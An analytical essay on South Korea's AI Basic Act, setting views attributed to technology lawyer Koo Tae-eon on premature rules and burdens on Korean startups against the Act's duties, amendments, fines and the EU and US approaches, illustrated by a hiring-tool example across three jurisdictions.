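# Koo Tae-eon on Regulation and Innovation in Korean AI Policy, with the EU and US Comparison

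## Who Koo Tae-eon is and what Korea's AI law requires

Koo Tae-eon (구태언, also written Taeeon Koo or Ted Koo) is a South Korean technology lawyer and former cybercrime prosecutor. The view attributed to Koo is that rules on artificial intelligence (AI) should not get ahead of the technology or burden Korean startups more than global platforms. Koo's own wording may well differ, as a published remark by Koo from 2023 concerns a law firm's services, not AI rules. The rules at issue are mainly in the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act), South Korea's general AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

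### Koo's career

As a prosecutor, Koo specialised in cybercrime in the Computer Investigation Division, now called the Advanced Crime Investigation Division. In 2006 Koo was working on information technology, intellectual property and digital forensics at Kim & Chang, a large Seoul law firm. In 2012 Koo founded a boutique firm, Tech & Law, which offered ordinary legal advice and "regulatory innovation consulting" to companies in fields such as fintech, digital healthcare, e-commerce and e-sports. These details come from Asia Economy's *Lin TMT Team "Providing Customized Close Solutions for Complex IT Technology and Regulations"*, an April 2023 profile. By then Koo was leading the technology, media and telecommunications team at another firm, Lin, with more than 30 legal experts.

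Koo has also co-chaired the Legal Tech Industry Council, which the Korea Startup Forum, a lobbying association of startups, set up in December 2020 for companies that sell software for legal work. Its 20 member companies elected him alongside Lim Young-ik, the head of the legal-technology company Intellicon, according to Kim's *Korea Startup Forum Launches 'Legal Tech Industry Council'*. One of the council's three divisions was for "institutional improvement", which in Korean policy language usually means changing laws and rules. The launch declaration was about bringing digital tools to the legal profession and protecting legal data, and did not mention AI regulation.

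It is unclear where Koo works now. The entry *Taeeon Koo* in Best Lawyers, a peer-review directory, lists Koo's current firm as TEK & LAW and field as telecommunications law. The 2023 profile places Koo at Lin. Koo may have left Lin since then, or the directory entry may be out of date.

Koo's clients have a stake in how Korea regulates technology. In the 2023 profile Koo described the Lin team as serving "clients ranging from large IT companies to small startups", and the team also takes international clients. It has advised on large leaks of personal data, internal controls at cryptocurrency exchanges and the rules for electric scooters. Because the team works for large companies as well as the startups that compete with them, its client list does not establish Koo as the startups' paid advocate. A law firm can also profit from the rules themselves. In September 2026 Lin took part in a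 free seminar for up to 120 people on what companies should do now that the AI Basic Act is in force. Selectstar (2026) announced the seminar in *AI 서비스, AI 기본법 시행 이후 무엇을 준비해야 할까요?*, promising advice on whether the Act covers a given service and how to test a service before launch. The announcement did not mention Koo.

### How the Act came about and what it is for

The Act grew out of 19 bills. Five came from the ruling party of the time, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The National Assembly passed the merged text on 26 December 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Act was promulgated as Law No. 20676 on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Assembly had passed a first amendment before the Act took effect, and a revised version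 of the Act and its decree followed in July 2026.

Sources differ on whether Korea's AI Basic Act was the first law of its kind. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, counts Korea as second after the European Union, which passed its AI Act in 2024. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the Korean law the world's first national framework of the kind, which can also be right because the EU is not a nation.

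The law's full title, the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, reflects its two purposes, industrial policy and regulation. The science minister must draw up a plan every three years for promoting AI technology and the AI industry, and the state supports research, technical standards and the adoption of AI by companies and public bodies. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, divides the Act into three parts. The first two cover policy bodies and support for industry, and only the last sets obligations to ensure trust. The official bilingual text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) follows much the same order, with the national plan and the presidential council on AI strategy in the chapter after the general provisions.

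양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes the Act as a mixture of a European model based on basic rights and an American model based on promoting industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion. A critic who calls the whole Act overregulation is therefore also objecting to a good deal of state support for AI companies. The argument about startups has to be about the third part.

### Which companies the Act regulates

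The duties fall on two kinds of "AI businesses" recognised by the Act. An AI developer builds and supplies AI. An AI-using business offers a product or service that runs on AI supplied by somebody else. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) names Naver, the Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI as examples of developers. Its example of an AI-using business is Wrtn Technologies, a Korean company whose writing service runs on AI models.

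Many companies that use AI are in neither group. A studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it counts as a user, and users do not have the duties of an AI business. A company also does not become an AI business just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot. It does become one when it provides AI to its customers. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a legal advice column for companies, 정 and 이 (2026) give the example of an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chat, which makes it an AI-using business.

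These definitions do not depend on nationality or size, which bears on the complaint about Korean startups and global platforms. OpenAI is a developer under the Act just as Naver is. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law-review article, covers a further provision on designating a local representative, which gives the ministry someone in Korea to deal with when a foreign company has no office there. On paper, then, the Act binds Korean and foreign companies alike, but whether the ministry can enforce it equally against them is a separate question. Small companies are covered too. A company of five people that builds a product on another company's model is an AI business from the day it offers the product.

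### Risk-based regulation

An AI business's duties depend mainly on what its AI does. This design is usually called risk-based regulation, because the law sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the higher-risk classes. For example, the supplier of a tool that decides who gets a loan has to manage the risk, keep records and put a person in charge of oversight, while the law leaves alone a tool that recommends songs because it can do little damage. *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026) names the EU AI Act as the influential example of such tiers and contrasts it with a lighter approach in the United States.

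The argument for this design is that it concentrates effort where the danger is. A single set of duties for all AI would be either too heavy for the song recommender or too light for the loan tool. But someone has to sort the uses in advance. A list of risky uses can go out of date as the technology changes, and if the law describes them in general terms instead, a company may not know which class its product is in until the regulator tells it. Because the class depends on the use, a startup whose software screens job applicants can also face heavier duties than a very large company that sells a photo filter. Defenders would reply that a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company that supplied the software.

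Korea's version is only partly risk-based in this sense, because only one of the Act's three criteria is the seriousness of the use. The other two are whether the AI generates content and how much computing went into training it. AI that meets none of the three is unregulated under the Act, as Chambers notes.

### High-impact AI

The first trigger is "high-impact AI", the Act's term for systems that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Typical fields are lending, insurance, hiring and medicine, but a system in one of them qualifies only if it makes or significantly influences a decision about a person. Software that books meeting rooms for a hospital is therefore unlikely to qualify.

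Before a company offers a product, it must itself review whether the AI in it is high-impact. If it cannot tell, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for an official confirmation. A supplier of high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risk and measures to protect users. It must also arrange for human oversight, keep documents that show what it has done, and be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible.

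The duty to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights is softer than the Act's other duties. Suppliers "should endeavour" to make this assessment, as Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) put it in *TMT 2025*, so a company that makes an honest attempt but produces a poor assessment has probably complied. This concession to industry weakens the claim that the Act copies the strictest foreign model. It also leaves people rejected by an AI system with less protection than the phrase "impact assessment" might suggest.

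The decree and the ministry's guidelines determine much of what the Act means in practice. The five sets of guidelines cover transparency, safety, how to recognise high-impact AI, the duties that follow from it, and impact assessment. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* treats the ministry's rulemaking as a recalibration of the Act in response to mounting controversy, covering points such as the definition of high-impact AI and which businesses must protect which people. Companies benefit because a ministry can correct a guideline much faster than a parliament can correct a statute, but the ministry can also tighten rules it has relaxed.

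### Generative AI and very large models

The second trigger is generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, sound, images or video. A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users beforehand that it runs on AI. If the AI is generative, the company must also label the output as AI-generated. The Act requires a clearer notice or label where sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing.

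According to 정 and 이, companies can put the notice in the terms of service, in a manual or on the screen, and can use a label that people notice or one that only machines can read. There are exceptions when the use of AI is already obvious or when a business uses the AI only for internal work. The online shop with the chatbot may only need to add a line above the chat window and a label on the replies.

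The third trigger is the amount of computing used to train an AI system. The Act imposes safety duties above a threshold, which the decree that took effect with the Act set at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The supplier must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor for safety incidents and respond to them. Training on that scale costs far more than a startup can normally raise, so these duties fall on the largest developers. They are the Act's clearest example of a burden that grows with the size of the company.

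### What this means for a small company

Suppose a Korean startup sells a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on a model from OpenAI. The startup did not build the model, so it is an AI-using business. Hiring is one of the sensitive fields, and a ranking is likely to influence who gets an interview. The startup therefore has to review before launch whether its tool is high-impact, and should probably ask the ministry. If it is high-impact, the startup needs the risk plan, the explanations, the human oversight and the records. It must give notice that the product uses AI. If the tool also drafts messages to applicants, the labelling duty applies.

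The startup will probably find the explanations hardest to provide. It can describe the instructions and data it gave the model, but it can't see how OpenAI trained the model. The law requires explanations only as far as technically possible, which helps the startup, though it is unclear how much. A large developer that sold its own hiring tool would have the same duties but much more of the information needed to meet them.

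The startup also has to consider rules outside the AI Basic Act. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights to object to certain automated decisions and to ask for an explanation, as Ko and colleagues point out, and the Financial Services Commission has drafted separate AI guidelines for finance. The government acknowledges the risk of overlap. In *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 조 (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, addressed this on 6 November 2026. Ha said that ministries would follow a common direction centred on the AI Basic Act when they write or amend their own laws, so that companies could predict what was coming. If ministries do follow it, the Act's categories will matter well beyond the Act's own penalties.

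### Fines and the grace period

Those penalties are modest, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars. In the Act as first passed, the fine applies to a company that fails to give the advance notice about AI, fails to appoint a required local representative, or ignores a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. So a startup that gets its risk plan wrong would normally receive an order first, and would risk a fine only if it disobeyed.

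The maximum fine is 30 million won for every company, which is negligible for a global platform but perhaps a few months of an engineer's salary for a startup. Still, the review before launch, the documents and the legal advice needed to comply are likely to cost most startups more than the fine.

The ministry also announced a grace period of at least one year from the day the Act took effect, during which it would guide companies instead of fining them. Ordinary fines could therefore start in late January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, complaints about the Act concern the cost of preparing for it and uncertainty about what it requires.

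## The case against early rules and extra burdens on Korean startups

The view attributed to Koo is that a law written before a technology has settled will regulate the wrong things, and that Korean startups bear costs that global platforms avoid. Either claim could be true without the other, since a hasty law could burden all companies equally and a well-timed one could still burden small companies most.

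Koo came close to the second claim in June 2022, at a National Assembly forum on digital platforms. Speaking as chair of the Legal Tech Industry Council, Koo said that more than 30 Korean companies were launching new services. Koo added that the government and lawyers' professional bodies "must cooperate promptly" to nurture companies that could compete with global big tech, according to Kim's *'Legal Tech' Industry Should Consider Consumer Welfare... Government's Role is Conflict Mediation*. Koo was asking for help against large foreign competitors, not complaining that they escaped Korean rules, and the Assembly did not pass the AI Basic Act until two and a half years later. The fuller arguments come from other lawyers, economists and business groups, and Koo may not accept all of them.

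### The timing of the law

In *AX자율규제, 장식품이 아니라 주력 규제가 돼야*, a newspaper column by a lawyer, 이 (2026) argues that lawmaking is inherently slow because a government has to give notice of a bill, have it reviewed and get it through the Assembly. 이 adds that officials know less about the technology than companies do, and concludes that self-regulation by companies should be the main form of regulation. By contrast, Choi (2026) writes in *기술 대혁신 시대, 법은 무엇을 '패치'해야 하나* that developers replace their foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, every few months.

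The case against early rules was also made on economic grounds at a July 2023 forum held by a federation of three Korean law associations. According to Asia Economy's *AI Regulation Discussed at the UN*, the concern was that rules introduced while the risks are unclear could make the AI industry lose its competitiveness, and the proposed remedy was "soft regulation" such as guidelines.

The slowness of legislation can also be a reason to start early, though. If a law takes years to make, a parliament that waits for the technology to settle will have its rules years after the harm, and AI may never settle. Some rules also stay useful much longer than others. A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine will make sense whatever technology the machine uses. The Act's computing threshold is based on the assumption that danger increases with the amount of computing, so it will miss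 dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less.

The Act's early history is stronger evidence for the critics. On 25 February 2025, two months after the vote, the Korean AI Law Society set up a committee of 65 experts to work on amendments, with Choi chairing its general subcommittee. Companies were complaining that they could not tell what "high-impact AI" covered, or how to meet a requirement that AI be safe, reliable and accessible. A senior official at the Ministry of Science and ICT explained the vagueness by saying the ministry had chosen to "enact the law first and supplement it later", according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*.

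The ministry was slow to supplement the Act. It missed its June 2025 deadline for draft decrees, as the Stimson Center notes. In May 2026, four months after the Act took effect, the notices defining high-impact AI were still not formally in force, although guidelines gave the criteria, according to Chambers. This is good evidence of haste, though the problem was that the ministry had not finished writing the definition, not that the technology had overtaken it.

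### What the amendments and bills show

The amendments in force since 21 July 2026 give little evidence of whether the original duties worked badly, because they mostly added support. They strengthened measures for bringing AI into the public sector and created a scheme for confirming AI products and services for public procurement, which 정 and 이 distinguish from the confirmation that a system is high-impact. The scheme could help a little-known startup sell to a government office.

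Lawmakers then filed nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. By 7 August, seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee and two were still open for public notice. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes eight of the nine.

Only two of the bills would clearly make things easier for companies. Lee Hun-gi's bill would add to the Act the principle that developers may train AI on non-personal data. Kim Woo-young's bill would remove the labelling duty where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background.

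Five would add duties or protections:

- Kim Seong-won's bill would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun's would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in other software) may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to run security reviews and control access when they use AI.
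- Jeon Jong-deok's would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work to employees or manage them.
- Another would count children and teenagers among the groups vulnerable to AI, for whom the state would have to make protective policies.

The eighth, from Ahn Cheol-soo, would divide the labelling duty. Developers would add machine-readable marks to output, and companies offering a service would add marks visible to people.

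A critic can fairly read Kim Woo-young's bill as proof that the Act was rushed, since people were already correcting photographs with AI in 2024 and the drafters could have dealt with it then. The bill on agents looks more like a reasonable update, because a law passed in 2024 could hardly have anticipated how companies would use agents in 2026. An Assembly official quoted by 안 says that the Act is new and that the bills respond to needs that came up in running it.

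I would not put much weight on the number nine, as ten lawmakers are enough to file a bill.

The direction of the bills matters more, since most of them would extend the Act. If its main fault were too much regulation too soon, lawmakers would presumably be trying to cut it back. This does not refute the claim that the Act came too early, because a law can also go wrong by leaving things out. But an omission does not burden a startup until someone fills it, and the same gap would exist if there were no law at all.

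Constant revision of the rules also burdens companies. A company that has just worked out how to label its output may have to do it again if Ahn's bill passes. Large companies have staff for this.

### Reverse discrimination

Korean industry uses the term "reverse discrimination" for rules that in practice bind domestic companies but not their foreign competitors. The complaint predates the AI Basic Act. In January 2022, Asia Economy's *Native IT Companies May Lose Home Ground to Foreign Firms* described Korean platforms spending money and staff on compliance while global companies stalled. In March 2025, Asia Economy's *Silent on ChatGPT, but Why Not on Domestic Technology?* reported the same complaint in legal technology, Koo's own field. In it, Kim Hu-gon, a lawyer at the firm Robax, asked the Ministry of Justice to understand the difficulties of Korean legal-technology companies, including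 reverse discrimination. Kim also thought these companies could withstand foreign competition by offering distinctive services, as Naver has against Google in search.

The term covers two problems, enforcement and fixed costs. 정 (2025), in *플랫폼 규제의 문제점과 정책적 시사점*, a report for a free-market institute, argues that Korea often has trouble enforcing competition law against foreign businesses, so new platform rules would probably fall mainly on domestic ones. As an example of a fixed cost, suppose a legal review costs 20 million won. A company with 1,000 customers pays 20,000 won per customer, while a company with 10 million pays 2 won. 김 (2026), in *글로벌 플랫폼과 로컬 플랫폼 간 동태적 경쟁과 국내시장 기준 규제의 문제*, uses average fixed costs in this way to argue that rules imposed in advance could widen the gap between global and local platforms.

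Both works are about competition rules for platforms, so they support the complaint about the AI Basic Act only by analogy. The fixed-cost argument carries over quite well, because a review before launch costs money whichever law requires it. But that argument is about a company's size rather than its nationality, so Naver has the same advantage over a Korean startup as OpenAI does.

The argument about enforcement against foreign companies has weakened. In 2024 Korea's privacy regulator imposed substantial penalties on several foreign companies, and Ko and colleagues list stricter oversight of foreign businesses as one of the three main trends in Korean technology regulation. Fines under the AI Basic Act are much smaller, but the privacy cases show that a Korean regulator can penalize companies abroad when it has the powers and is willing to use them.

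### The domestic representative

To address the enforcement problem, the Act requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in Korea. Under the decree that took effect in January 2026, a foreign AI business without an office in Korea needs a representative only if it meets any of three tests: total yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won, yearly AI sales of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. The representative submits safety results to the ministry and applies for confirmation of whether a system is high-impact. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, the foreign company is responsible.

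These thresholds are low enough to cover the global platforms that the complaint is usually about, but they exclude small foreign companies selling AI services to Koreans online. The ministry can contact a Korean startup of the same size but may have nobody to reach at its foreign rival. So the rule reduces the disadvantage Korean startups face against global platforms, but not against small foreign competitors.

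A representative also gives the ministry little leverage. A company that refuses to appoint one risks only the Act's small fine. The rule works mainly because large companies want to keep doing business in Korea and would rather not openly break its law.

### A shop, a chatbot and a foreign model

If the online shop with the customer-service chatbot is Korean and the language model belongs to a foreign company, the shop has to give notice, label the replies and check whether the chatbot is high-impact. The check is easy as long as the chatbot only answers questions about deliveries and returns. If the shop later lets the chatbot decide who may pay in instalments, it could count as high-impact, because lending is one of the sensitive fields.

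The safety duties for very large models fall only on the model's maker, and only if the model is above the computing threshold. The two overlap on labelling, and Ahn's bill would resolve this by giving each its own kind of label. The shop might be slightly worse off under the bill, since it can currently choose a label that only machines read.

The rules are indeed easier to enforce against the shop than against the maker. An official can check the shop's compliance by opening its website, and the ministry knows where to send a correction order. To check the maker's compliance, the ministry needs training and testing records that are probably abroad, and it has to request them through the representative. But the shop's easily enforced duties, a notice and a label, cost almost nothing, and the grace period covers mistakes for now.

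Weak enforcement against a foreign model developer puts Korean companies that build their own models, such as Naver, at a disadvantage. The shop competes instead with other retailers, perhaps including a foreign one that sells to Koreans using a similar chatbot but gives no notice.

The Act does not cover the shop's larger worries. The model's maker can raise its price, or the model can go down on a busy day. If the chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the customer will complain to the shop. Kim (2026) reports for the news service Edaily that on 22 July 2026 the science ministry brought Korean platform companies together with Korean and foreign AI companies to discuss pricing changes, interruptions, data handling and accountability. They were working towards self-regulation, which 이 recommends. Large platforms may benefit from such talks. A small shop has little to bargain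 with and would probably do better with a rule, which counts against the assumption that less law always suits small companies.

### What startups report

Asia Economy's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reported in January 2026 that only 2% of AI startups had a plan for responding to the Act. That figure matches a December 2025 survey of 101 AI companies by Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports startups, in which 2% is two companies. The survey covered preparation before the Act took effect, when companies were still waiting for final guidance, so it shows that startups were unready but does not measure what compliance costs them.

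One startup employee, who handles policy and outside relations alone, told Asia Economy that 420 pages of decrees and guidelines had made other work nearly impossible. Working out how the rules apply to a product takes much longer than reading them. The employee still thought the company was relatively well off to have someone for the job at all. Startups without legal staff were looking for law firms. There was also concern that developers would treat their products as high-impact as a precaution, even when they were not, which would cost more than any fine and would not appear in the ministry's records.

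In a survey about regulation in general by the Korea Employers Federation, a business lobby, 64.3% of startups under seven years old said that regulation restricted their business. Their main complaints were barriers to entry and licensing, at 49.7%, and labour rules such as the 52-hour working week, at 49%, according to KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site. At a Korea Startup Forum event in September 2026, a former chairman regretted the failure of Tada, a van-hailing service that had to stop its main business after a change in transport law in 2020, Financial News (2026) reports. Entry barriers and the transport law keep companies out of a market, whereas the AI Basic Act lets them in but adds paperwork.

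The Act also gives small companies priority in parts of its support for industry. Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, object to this preference because they think Korea needs scale to compete. They also object to the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact category as paperwork that adds little real accountability. It is hard to argue both that the Act sacrifices startups to large companies and that it favours startups too much, although a startup that pays for compliance and never receives a grant could reasonably feel that only the first is true.

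Defenders of the Act also argue that clear rules justify the burden of complying with them. KoreaTechDesk suggested in February 2026 that clarity could act as a signal of trust for companies selling to hospitals, chipmakers and transport operators, and pointed to five Korean AI companies with early export success. But the Act was only a few weeks old, so it can hardly have caused that success, and it offered little clarity because its central category still lacked a formal definition.

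Legal technology is a stronger example. LawTalk, a platform for finding and consulting lawyers, had a long dispute with the legal profession over whether its service was permissible. Asia Economy's *Bipartisan Forum on AI Regulation Supplementation* reports that Kim Byungpil, a professor at KAIST, argued at a forum in December 2025 that the Assembly should write clear legal grounds for such services to prevent "wasteful disputes". He said it should decide for each type of service whether to allow it freely, require notification or a permit, or restrict it. Startups in Koo's own industry had suffered because the law left their position unclear, and waiting for the technology to settle would not have helped them.

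## The comparison with the EU and the United States

Koo is not known to have commented publicly on the EU AI Act or American AI policy. The closest statement is the June 2022 request for government help against global big tech, which is as consistent with American policy as with the promotional half of Korea's own Act. Other Korean lawyers and economists do make the comparison, usually to argue that Korea has taken too much from Europe and too little from the United States. But Europe has postponed much of its strict law, and American companies face more rules than the term "light-touch" suggests.

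### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four classes, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) contrasts with Korea's simpler scheme. The EU Act bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses are legal but carry most of the duties. The main duty for limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, is to disclose the use of AI. The Act does not regulate minimal-risk systems.

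A system can be high-risk in two ways. "Stand-alone" systems qualify because of what people use them for. 안, 박 and 장, of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, give biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and essential services as examples. Other systems qualify because they are safety parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Before selling the system, the supplier must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the supplier does this check itself. A company that uses a high-risk system must, among other duties, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep its logs for at least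 six months.

The maximum fine for a banned use is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For breaking the high-risk or transparency duties, it is 15 million euros or 3%. For small companies and startups, the lower of the two figures applies. A startup with revenue of 2 million euros therefore risks at most 60,000 euros for a high-risk violation, while a large company with revenue of 10 billion euros risks up to 300 million.

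Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won for every company, whereas the European maximum rises with company size. This difference is relevant to the complaint that rules burden startups more than platforms. The European fine is much harsher, even for startups, but more proportionate.

### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU adopted the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them to December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products now start in August 2028, according to *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). The transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, 정 and 이 point out, so chatbots in Europe already have to identify themselves as AI.

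The delay supports the critics' argument about timing. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. Korea had a similar problem with its definition of high-impact AI. Both legislatures set dates that their rule-writers could not meet, which suggests that such laws are harder to plan than their drafters expected.

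It is much weaker evidence about whether risk classes are a good idea, because the EU kept the classes, the duties and the fines. The stand-alone high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody can yet know whether they prevent discrimination or drive companies away. A company may have given up a product in anticipation, but that would be evidence about the effects of uncertainty as much as about the duties themselves.

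The cost estimates are also uncertain. 송 estimates that compliance costs 29,300 euros a year for each system, or roughly 50 million won, which is more than the largest Korean fine. That figure is very close to one in a 2021 study for the European Commission, done three years before the EU settled the final text of its AI Act, so it is better treated as a rough guess.

Because of the EU's delay, Korea could start fining companies over high-risk AI before the EU's equivalent duties begin. If Korea's grace period on fines ends in January 2027, the ministry could then fine the maker of a hiring tool for ignoring an order about its risk plan. For most of 2027, a startup selling only in Seoul could face high-risk duties that a rival selling only in Berlin does not. This is a better argument that Korea moved too early than the general claim that it copied Europe.

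### What the United States regulates

Mulrenan describes the American approach as light-touch, which is fair for federal AI law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. According to *歐美 AI 監管死線逼近* (TechNews, 2026), the country had no complete federal framework as of July 2026, and state rules were taking effect separately.

Older federal laws still apply to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about its AI, and an employer that discriminates is liable whether a manager or a program made the choice. These laws forbid certain results rather than sorting technology into classes, and they mostly let companies decide how to avoid those results.

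State and local governments have added their own rules. California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An Illinois law that took effect the same month bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

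In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies have to keep complying until a court or Congress intervenes.

The American system is permissive but inconsistent for a foreign startup. TechNews reports that vague and inconsistent rules have pushed AI developers to interpret the law themselves and turn abstract requirements into specific instructions for their chatbots. Korean companies also complain that "high-impact AI" is vague, so avoiding a single general law does not prevent vagueness.

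### One hiring tool in three places

Suppose the Korean startup whose tool ranks job applicants, using a model from OpenAI, sells it to employers in Seoul, Berlin and New York.

| | South Korea | EU | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Probably high-impact | High-risk | No general risk class; covered by the city's hiring-tool law |
| Maker | Risk plan, explanations, oversight, records | Similar duties, plus data checks, conformity assessment and registration | Few direct duties, but possible liability for discrimination |
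| Employer | Probably no duties under the AI Basic Act | Oversight, logs, notice to applicants | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants |
| Largest AI-specific fine | 30 million won | 15 million euros or 3% of revenue; the lower figure for a startup | 1,500 dollars per violation, which can recur daily |
| High-risk duties start | January 2026, with fines suspended | December 2027 | Not applicable; audits since 2023 |

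The classification is clearest in Europe, where the Act lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The maker of a listed tool can sometimes avoid the high-risk class by showing that the tool does only a minor preparatory task. This tool cannot qualify for that exception because it profiles people by ranking them. If the startup added a feature that judged applicants' emotions from their video interviews, the EU would ban the feature, and the higher maximum fine would apply. The Korean Act has no banned class, so the same feature would at most be high-impact.

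The employer's legal position varies more across jurisdictions than the maker's. In Korea, an employer that buys the ranking tool for its own recruitment is probably a user rather than an AI business. It may have duties under privacy law, but the AI Basic Act places the duties on the startup and none on the employer, even though the employer makes the decision. European law divides the duties between them, while New York City's law applies mainly to the employer.

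Korean startups have a real grievance that critics of the Act rarely mention. A small supplier has to explain and document a decision that a much larger customer makes. Fixing this would require more regulation, because the Act would have to cover employers too.

Companies in the United States also risk more than New York's small fine, because a rejected applicant can sue under federal discrimination law. If one of the largest employers discriminates intentionally, that law allows up to 300,000 dollars in damages per person on top of lost pay. A biased ranking is usually unintentional, and then the applicant can recover lost pay but not those damages. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a large maker of hiring software could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age-discrimination claim. One such case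 could cost a startup far more than the Korean fine, but it comes only after people have missed out on jobs and only if somebody finds the money to sue.

### The critique of risk-based regulation

In *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, 전 (2025), an economist writing for the Center for Free Enterprise, a Korean free-market institute, repeats the complaint about unclear categories but also reports that companies welcomed the Act for reducing uncertainty about policy. Both can be true if a company knows there will be a law but doesn't know whether it applies to them. One way to make the categories clearer is to name the uses in more detail, as the European list does, though this makes the law longer and means it needs updating more often.

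In the Center's press release on the report, 전 argues for proportionate, tailored rules instead of uniform ones for an industry that is still innovating. Defenders of risk classes say they are providing something close to this. The two sides disagree less about the principle than about whether Korea's categories are tailored well enough, and someone could accept all of 전's argument and still want a high-risk class for hiring.

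Kim and Omaar object that the Act creates paperwork without real accountability and defines AI too broadly. In the English version of their report, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), they praise the Act's ambition in joining strategy, promotion and regulation, but call its regulatory mandates "blunt". They want the National Assembly to change the structure of the law, so better guidelines alone would not satisfy them.

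A startup can write an excellent risk plan for a hiring tool that still ranks women lower than equally qualified men. New York's audit comes closer to testing the result, because the auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Records are still useful after something has gone wrong, because without them an applicant has little chance of showing how the tool reached its ranking, and the startup has little chance of showing that the ranking was fair.

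Computing thresholds are easier to criticise. 전 points to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a high-performing model built at low cost. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of Korea's 10^26.

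The tenfold difference between the two thresholds also suggests that nobody knows the right number. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate a model below it as risky on other grounds. The criticism applies only to the rules for very large models. A hiring tool, for example, is high-risk because of its use, regardless of how much computing went into it.

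Other critics think the law has the wrong target. In Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*, a company representative named Baek argued that rules should target misuse rather than the technology itself. K.S. Park of the Korean digital-rights group Open Net (2025) told a conference in Nashville that the Korean and EU laws share this fault. In Park's view, they burden thinking and decision-making, which American constitutional law protects as free speech, merely because a machine does them. Park's position shows that not all Korean rights advocates want a stricter Act.

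The argument works well for a chatbot that discusses politics, but less well for hiring, where harm often involves no misuse. An employer can use a ranking tool exactly as its maker intended, and the tool can still reject older applicants because it was trained on past decisions that favoured the young. A rule against misuse would not cover this, but a discrimination law that applies to both people and machines would. That is probably the strongest argument for the American approach.

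Korean lawyers also differ over how closely to follow Europe. The law professor Hwang Chang-geun doubts that the EU's tight regulation is necessarily appropriate, because the risks are unclear, Asia Economy reports. Another law professor, Choi Kyung-jin, wanted Korea to keep pace with other countries in its approach to risk. A lawyer named Kang went further than Hwang, calling for a shift from European restriction to American promotion, according to Asia Economy's *Lecture at the 'Legal Tech AI Special Exhibition' hosted by Law Times*. Kang said Europe had lost its engineers and its market to American companies and was regulating until its own companies grew.

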